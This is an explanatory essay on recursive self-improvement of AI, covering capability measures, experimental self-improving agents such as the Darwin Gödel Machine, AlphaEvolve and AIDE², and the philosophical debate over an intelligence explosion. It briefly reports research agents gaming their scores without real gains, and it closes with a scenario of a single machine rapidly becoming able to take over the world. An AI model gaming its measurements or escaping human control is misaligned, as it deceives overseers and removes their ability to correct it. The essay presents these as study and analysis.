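# Recursive self-improvement of AI and the range of outcomes after an intelligence explosion

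## Background: how AI progress is made and measured

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building their successors. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people could. Each machine would then design a more capable one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

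Part of that loop now exists. AI systems write code and carry out research at the companies that develop them, though people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the data centres, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Several heads of AI companies already speak of "the singularity", roughly the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk say that it has arrived, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says the world is in its foothills. Such remarks are hard to test because they don't distinguish AI that helps with research from AI progress that drives further progress. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what goes into a model.

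### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers train it in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a program gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts a vast body of text well. Later stages reward it for correct answers and finished tasks. How capable the model becomes depends on the computing power used to train it (training compute), the data, and the algorithms, meaning the model's design and the method for training it.

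Much of the research that produces better algorithms is trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change, trains smaller models with and without it, and keeps it if it helps. This testing can use far more computing power than training the final model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experimental training that did not directly shape any publicly available model. A newer use of the same chips is running finished models to work on a company's research, which takes what the field calls inference compute.

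Researchers measure progress in algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A method that needs a third of the compute triples efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give a long-run example using GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an improvement of roughly two and a half times a year.

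Gains from more compute and better algorithms multiply. Suppose a company triples the efficiency of its training methods in a year and also triples the compute it uses for training. To match the new model with last year's methods, it would need 3 × 3 = 9 times last year's compute. The company's "effective compute" has therefore grown ninefold.

Real growth has been faster than in this example. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and pretraining efficiency about threefold a year, for a combined growth of twelve- to fifteenfold a year. The efficiency figure is less certain, with estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining to tenfold a year for the whole training process.

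Increasing training compute requires chips, electricity and money, while increasing efficiency requires ideas and experiments. AI systems might supply ideas in large numbers without anyone building a new factory, so most arguments about recursive self-improvement start from efficiency.

This separation is clean only if a new method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. But Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that pretraining efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale and only 1.5 at small scale. Some of the gain from better algorithms may therefore have appeared only because training runs kept getting bigger, and it might shrink if they stopped growing.

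### Four things that share a name

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only for one that has fully automated that process. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and define narrower ones.

The weakest form of recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop, in which a system's output later becomes its input. Nearly every technology has one. Engineers design new computers on old computers, and AI has had such loops for a long time, so we can conclude very little from the mere fact that AI helps to build AI.

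Full automation of AI research is a much stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues call the underlying ability automatability, meaning that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could have such AI and still employ human researchers, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. Good's argument leaves out the possibility that a company could replace them all and still see its progress slow, because each discovery made the next one harder to find.

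The acceleration of AI progress is self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing hardware. This does not require full automation, because the definition holds the number of people constant rather than setting it to zero. Recent progress is hard to interpret because these inputs have been growing quickly. Staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. This growth alone could explain a faster pace of progress.

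A growth curve can also become infinite in finite time. Suppose AI software takes twelve months to double in efficiency. If every later doubling also takes twelve months, growth is exponential, which is fast but does not count as acceleration here because the doubling time stays the same. If the next two doublings take nine and seven months, and every one after that takes six, progress accelerates and then settles at a faster rate. But if each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

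Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this last case, which exists only in equations. In reality, some limit would stop the growth before it became infinite. The term is more often used loosely to mean a self-sustaining acceleration strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Such an acceleration would transform the world even if growth never became infinite.

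### The time horizon

Outsiders can directly observe little of the research inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Public debate therefore relies heavily on two measures of finished models.

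METR's time horizon for an AI model is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

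A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent works. The agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

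The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each is self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score the result. Agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's studies. METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

For most of the measure's history, the longest time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly that pace became outdated. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model two and a half months older. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test suite had too few long tasks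 to tell the best models apart. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing the news site The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times behind these figures are estimates. Results were weaker on some tasks METR added that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had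 been clearly below it.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

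The same proportional gain in time horizon can also require different amounts of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Several quick doublings may mean only that models were in a range where task length matters little to difficulty.

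Critics object more to what people infer from the chart than to the chart itself. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam infers the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores, and this conversion may account for some of the gap. The direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own warnings about messy work.

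### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covers a wider range of tests. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many AI benchmarks into a single score, using a statistical model that estimates from overlapping results how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. Two AI models therefore need not have taken the same tests, though each needs at least four results. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch fixed it arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

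Cunningham and colleagues infer from Epoch's data that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*). At that rate, the ninefold growth in the earlier example would add about 14 points, more than two thirds of the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra led on the mathematics benchmarks with 170, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, which is closer to the daily work of AI research. By November 2026 two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met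 the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The index is built from benchmarks that are an imperfect guide to real work, and developers can also tune their models to do well on particular tests.

Epoch describes its index as linear: in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any measure of AI capability has even units like degrees Celsius. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress makes a straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other. The shape of a curve is therefore poor evidence for or against an explosion. Epoch holds that a change of slope still indicates faster or slower progress. If Lewis is right, even that inference needs care, and it could fail in the easy stretch that Fithian found in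 the time horizon.

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures. These measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by rewarding correct results. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. AI research includes both work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and work that is harder to check, such as deciding which line of research deserves a year of effort.

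Can AI progress feed on itself strongly enough to produce an intelligence explosion? If so, what good or bad outcomes could follow? Must people decide beforehand what future they want, or could a good one come about without that choice?

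## Kinds of self-improvement in AI systems

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts recent research on self-improvement by what improves and what does the improving. What improves may be a single answer, the model itself, the set of tasks on which the model practises, or the harness, which is the code around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Liu and colleagues use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and selects the ones to keep. An improver can be a fixed program, an AI agent or a team of people, and it can also be the thing that improves.

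### From a better answer to an automated laboratory

The weakest kind of self-improvement is a model revising its own answer. *AREX* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which an agent researches a question, gives its answer a confidence score, and refines the answer or starts again if the score is too low. The loop may improve the answer, but it doesn't change the agent's abilities. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which models without a reliable way to find their errors turned good answers into bad ones by revising them.

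Training a model on its own output has a more lasting effect. In STaR, an early example that Liu and colleagues describe, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and a program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers then train the model on that reasoning. The new model solves more problems, which yields more training material for the next round. In a later system, Absolute Zero, the model also invents the problems, and a computer checks the answers by running code. In both systems, the model improves over repeated rounds, but the training method stays as people wrote it.

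In a third approach, an agent rewrites its own harness without changing the model. This needs no training run, so small research groups can afford it, and most published experiments on self-improving agents use this approach.

A system can also find better algorithms or faster chip code that a company then uses to train the system's successor. Each round of improvement requires training a new model, which takes months, but the gain applies to everything the new model does.

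The most complete kind of self-improvement would be an AI workforce that runs the whole research process, from choosing the questions to training the next model and judging the result. Nobody had built one by July 2026, when Schlak reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026) that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that people still chose which piece of code the AI should improve, and that AI was not good enough at judging its own results. Jeff Clune, who has co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, put the chance of success at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

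This ordering reflects how much of the research process the self-improvement loop includes. It does not reliably indicate the size of the gains, since a clever harness can raise a score more than a small reduction in training time does.

### The test for recursion

Self-improvement is recursive if the improved system is also better at producing the next improvement. A system can score higher on a test without meeting this condition. Suppose an agent rewrites its own harness and goes from solving 20% of a set of programming tasks to solving 50%. If the gain came from a better tool for editing files, the tool should help with the next rewrite too, but if it came from tricks that work only on those tasks, the next rewrite will be no easier.

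A fair test gives the old and new improvers the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares the agents they produce. Liu and colleagues describe a version of this test in Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can rewrite its own procedure for modifying agents. Its developers freeze an improver, allow it a set number of attempts, and measure how far its best successor surpasses the common starting agent. Even with the same number of attempts, one improver may use much more computing power per attempt than another.

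### The Gödel machine

The oldest of the well-known designs meets this standard in theory. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run in parallel. One part interacts with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, while the other searches for proofs. The program contains axioms, which are formal statements that describe its hardware, its code and whatever its designers know about the environment. The axioms also define its utility *u*, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

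The proof searcher works through pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and a candidate proof. It stops when it finds a valid proof that

*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(leave the code alone and keep searching).

The program then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. The machine therefore changes itself only if waiting for an alternative would be worse, and Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is in this sense the best available. The left-hand side covers everything the new code will do, including its later rewrites, so one proof covers the whole chain of self-improvement that follows.

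Still, the machine maximises reward, and skill at self-improvement matters only as far as it brings reward. Schmidhuber points out that if repeating one simple action forever brought the most reward, the machine might delete its proof searcher.

The proof requirement is very hard to meet. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine must pass over some useful rewrites however long it searches. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide a non-trivial question about what an arbitrary program computes. Schmidhuber replies that a machine with a finite life does not need to handle arbitrary programs, and that some proofs are easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time the change takes.

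The larger, practical obstacle is that few of the changes that matter to a modern AI system follow from axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains an extra tool for running tests. The tool ought to help, but whether it does depends on the model's training and the task, and in some setups it may confuse the agent. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how a large language model will react. There are therefore theorems about the Gödel machine, but no record of its abilities growing. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version had to wait for capable language-model agents, and the best-known system built on them does not use proofs.

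### The Darwin Gödel Machine

That system is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with trial and error. It starts from one coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a cycle 80 times:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores improve an agent's odds and a large number of offspring reduces them, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
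2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The result is a new agent.
3. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents then go on to another 140.

On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software projects, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from ordinary engineering changes, such as letting agents view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, or make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. The changes also improved results with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original harness scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

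The archive mattered because progress was uneven. Two agents in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have dropped that line. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, a bad rewrite made later progress harder, and the results were worse.

Another experiment comes close to the test for recursion. The original agent did all the rewriting, no matter how good its offspring became. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at improving agents. The test was not clean, though, because the two runs diverged and the improvers were soon working on different agents.

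The design also assumes that an agent that codes better will rewrite itself better. According to Liu and colleagues, later work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes this system, which uses the performance of a whole lineage to guide its search.

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving on SWE-bench until the experiment ended, after 80 rewrites and about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains. Their best agent trailed the leading commercial systems of the time, and the system could not change its language model or the rule for choosing which agents to modify. A better harness, the software around the model, gets more out of the model, but at some point further improvements to it presumably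 add little.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, goes beyond the harness and changes code used in training. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a search that starts with a user supplying a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. AlphaEvolve then prompts two Gemini models with some of the better programs found so far, using a faster model to produce many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally produces better ones. The evaluator runs each new program, usually on easy tests first, and a database stores the results for later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model as the source of mutations.

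AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For the previous 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three quarters and beat it in a fifth.

The results inside Google matter more for recursive self-improvement. Training Gemini relies on kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on an AI chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for splitting a large matrix multiplication into pieces, which made one important kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve did in days work that had taken engineers months. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres.

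These gains are valuable to a company of Google's size but small as a contribution to AI progress. If pretraining efficiency improves about threefold a year, or roughly 0.3% a day, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of ordinary progress. The comparison is loose because a faster kernel saves chip time without reducing the number of calculations. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say one turn of the loop takes months.

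AlphaEvolve could in principle pass the test for recursion, because a cheaper training run leads to a better Gemini, which leads to a better AlphaEvolve. Checking this would require running the search with the old and new models on the same problems and working out how much of the difference came from AlphaEvolve's own contribution. Novikov and colleagues report no such comparison, and with a contribution of 1% the effect would be hard to detect. They do show one small loop within the system. AlphaEvolve evolves the instructions it sends to its models, and it did worse on the matrix problem when they switched this off.

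AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score the solutions, and writing that program can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which hidden constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Its use has grown within those limits. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), by May 2026 the system was a regular tool in designing the next generation of Google's AI chips, and engineers had built one of its circuit designs into the silicon.

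### AIDE² and the systems of 2026

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for recursion more directly with a system called AIDE², built at Weco AI, a company that develops such agents commercially. In the system's inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code, for example to train a machine-learning model to a higher score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness. A rewrite is kept only if the new research agent does better, at the same cost, on data that it never sees while working.

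In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last of which was number 85. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the staff-built agent on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

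The agent gamed its score less often, even though the loop selected for high scores. On a separate set of chip-programming tasks, the share of cases in which it raised its measured score without a matching real gain fell from 55% to 32%.

None of this shows recursion yet, because the human-made agent did all the rewriting in the main run. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, starting from the research agent as it stood after 47 rewrites. The human-made agent and a copy of the evolved agent both worked on improving it, with three runs of 50 steps each. The final grades averaged 0.782 with the human-made improver and 0.780 with the evolved one. The evolved improver got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but three runs are too few to rule out luck, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

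Both averages, like the main run, ended near 0.78. That may be about as high as any harness can get with the model the research agents used, in which case even a much better improver could have raised the result only slightly.

Liu and colleagues summarise a clearer result from another system, MetaRSI-v1. Its developers gave the original improver and an updated one the same starting system and matched budgets. The updated improver gained 7.2 points in the next round, and the original gained 4.9. Over five rounds, the gains totalled 26.2 and 20.7 points. By this measure the self-improvement was recursive, although the comparison leaves out the resources used to update the improver. The gains shrank from round to round in both cases, so recursive self-improvement can still slow down.

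### Whose self?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. It is hard to find a single thing in any of the systems above that improves itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites a harness around a model it cannot change. AlphaEvolve mostly improves things other than itself. In AIDE², an agent running on Anthropic's Claude rewrote an agent running on Google's Gemini.

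Salvaggio's point goes beyond the word itself because each loop depends on an automatic signal that stands in for human judgment. A signal that works for one part of a system may be useless for another, so quick progress on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, may not carry over to everything else needed to build a better model.

Salvaggio also doubts that a closed loop can supply enough variety, because many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas. In an experiment that Salvaggio cites, AI agents worked on the research questions behind unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the infrastructure for experiments, but they kept pursuing unproductive approaches instead of starting over.

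One reply is that the loop belongs to the research organisation, not to any one program. Google's models help improve its kernels and chips, its engineers use these to train better models, and the better models go into the next version of AlphaEvolve. On this view, the "self" is the company, including its people, computers and software. Acceleration could still be self-sustaining, since that does not require people to leave the loop.

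The reply answers the question about the word but leaves much of Salvaggio's case unanswered. The worry about variety can be at least partly addressed, since the Darwin Gödel Machine did better with its archive of varied agents than without it. The need for judgment is harder to address. If people still decide which questions are worth asking and when to abandon a line of work, the organisation can speed up only as far as they can keep up.

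Recursion is also much harder to test when the "self" is an organisation. Researchers can restart a small agent from the same point with a different improver. A company cannot repeat a year with the same staff and chips but the previous year's AI, so any figure for how much AI speeds up its research is an estimate.

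## The classical argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines could far surpass people by improving themselves was proposed decades before any system could test it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than people at all intellectual work, would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out that condition when they quote the passage.

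Good made his argument in only a few lines. In 1962 a critic said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people were easier to produce. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he gave no evidence for that figure. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may add up to little, because a sequence can rise at every step without passing a fixed ceiling, as 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on never reaches 2.

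### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the missing steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to identify the step that fails. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

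1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of energy, a ban or a lack of interest.

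Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers object that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything, but Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. Another objection is that intelligence may have evolved only by extraordinary luck, which we could easily overlook because only planets where it evolved have anyone to notice. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers conceded that this weakens the evolutionary argument and relied mainly on emulation. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Premise 1 has become much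 easier to accept now that models in 2026 can finish software tasks that take a person a working week.

Premise 2, the step from AI to AI+, depends on how people first build human-level AI, because some methods can't be improved to go beyond that level. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Beyond a certain point, making a brain emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent either. Chalmers expected machine learning to be different, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Companies build AI this way today, and their models have kept improving. Someone who rejects the premise would have to believe that human intelligence is close to the maximum, or that people's ability to build minds happens to stop at exactly the human level. Chalmers sees little reason to believe either.

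### The proportionality thesis

Good's explosion happens in premise 3, the step from AI+ to AI++. This step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build the most intelligent machine they can, and it is 10% more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, it can design a second machine at least 10% more intelligent than the best that people can design. The first machine is the best that people can design, so the second is at least 10% more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to each later machine.

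If the thesis fails, the gains shrink from one generation to the next, and the result depends on how fast they shrink. The table shows three cases, with human intelligence set at 1.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.6 | 117 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | 1.56 | none |
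| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving each time) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.214 |

If each gain is half the previous one, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail, the total gain never reaches 22%. In the middle case there is no ceiling, but intelligence takes more than 600 generations to double, so growth without limit can still fall far short of an explosion. The thesis also does not have to hold forever, since a steady 10% gain per generation produces a hundredfold increase in 49 generations.

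If each of those 49 generations took two years, the hundredfold increase would take almost a century. Chalmers expects AI+ to run on much faster hardware than the brain, which would shorten each generation. In theory, if each generation took half as long as the one before, growth would become infinite in finite time.

A parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley shows how much Good's argument depends on the proportionality thesis. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain would limit the gains in any case. Machine designers don't face that limit, because they can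 change the brain as well as what it learns. But the two arguments have the same form, so the form alone can't make an explosion likely.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

A 10% gain in intelligence means little without a scale to measure it on. Some researchers hold that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, or that a measure that works for people would not work for machines. Chalmers replies that the argument requires only some ability *G*, such as programming, that amplifies itself, and does not depend on the concept of intelligence.

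*G′*(x) is the highest level of *G* in any system that x can create. *G* amplifies itself if people can create a system with more *G* than they have and if, among the systems that follow, any system with more *G* than another also has at least proportionately more *G′*. If the best system that people can create has δ times the human level of *G*, its successor can have at least δ² times the human level, and the *n*th system at least δⁿ times.

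An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if nothing else improved with it. Chalmers therefore adds the condition that a high enough level of *G* must bring with it any given level of some other ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Systems with a lot of *G* could also meet this condition by building other systems that have that ability. Chalmers regards the strength of these links as an open question. The models of late 2026 give reason for caution, since even the leaders on Epoch AI's benchmark index fell short on Epoch's own work.

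The argument also depends on the units used to measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that if it succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as the logarithm. Steady gains of 10% become equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so each step is a smaller percentage gain than the last. Chalmers responds by using only measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. But intuition is a poor guide to whether one program is 10% or 20% more intelligent than another. Economists who study intelligence explosions today mostly avoid the problem by measuring something with natural units, such as algorithmic efficiency.

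### Whether design gets harder faster than designers improve

Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on it. Thorstad, also a philosopher, concentrates on it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, then argues against the assumptions about growth.

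Chalmers supported the thesis with an example. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is no evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

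Thorstad expects returns to fall mainly because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easiest ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that productivity falls because of the problems themselves, not the people working on them, so AI systems doing research would face the same decline.

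The chip example can also support the case for an explosion. Progress kept its pace through an eighteenfold fall in research productivity because the industry added enough people and money to compensate. In an intelligence explosion, the AI systems themselves would supply the extra effort, as each improvement made them faster, cheaper or better at research. An explosion could therefore happen even while productivity fell, as long as each improvement added more to the research effort than the next one required. Economists can write this condition as an equation.

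Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear growth in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every additional 400 points of advantage multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. The ratings alone therefore can't show whether returns are diminishing.

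Even explosive growth can stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite in 2026. Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Shortages of energy or materials, or a single slow step in the research process, could similarly end the growth of AI. Chalmers accepts that there are limits but thinks it would be surprising if human intelligence were near them. The two positions are compatible, since growth could level off far above the human level.

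Chalmers also argues that even if intelligence itself soon stops rising, AI could still be much faster and more numerous than people. He imagines a system that could achieve in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project about five years. In his view, such a system would be far beyond us even if its algorithms could not get much better.

Thorstad argues, without calling an explosion impossible, that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary prediction that needs extraordinary evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor other leading proponents have supplied it. That is a fair verdict on the arguments Thorstad examines, none of which included measurements of AI systems doing AI research. The practical implications are less clear. Chalmers thinks that even a 1% chance of an explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

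### One machine or a whole economy

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded an institute to work on the singularity, debated whether an intelligence explosion would happen inside one machine. *AI Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008) summarises Yudkowsky's argument that a machine would improve faster and faster as it became smarter, because it can rewrite its own source code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. On this account, a single computer with a large enough advantage in growth rate could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

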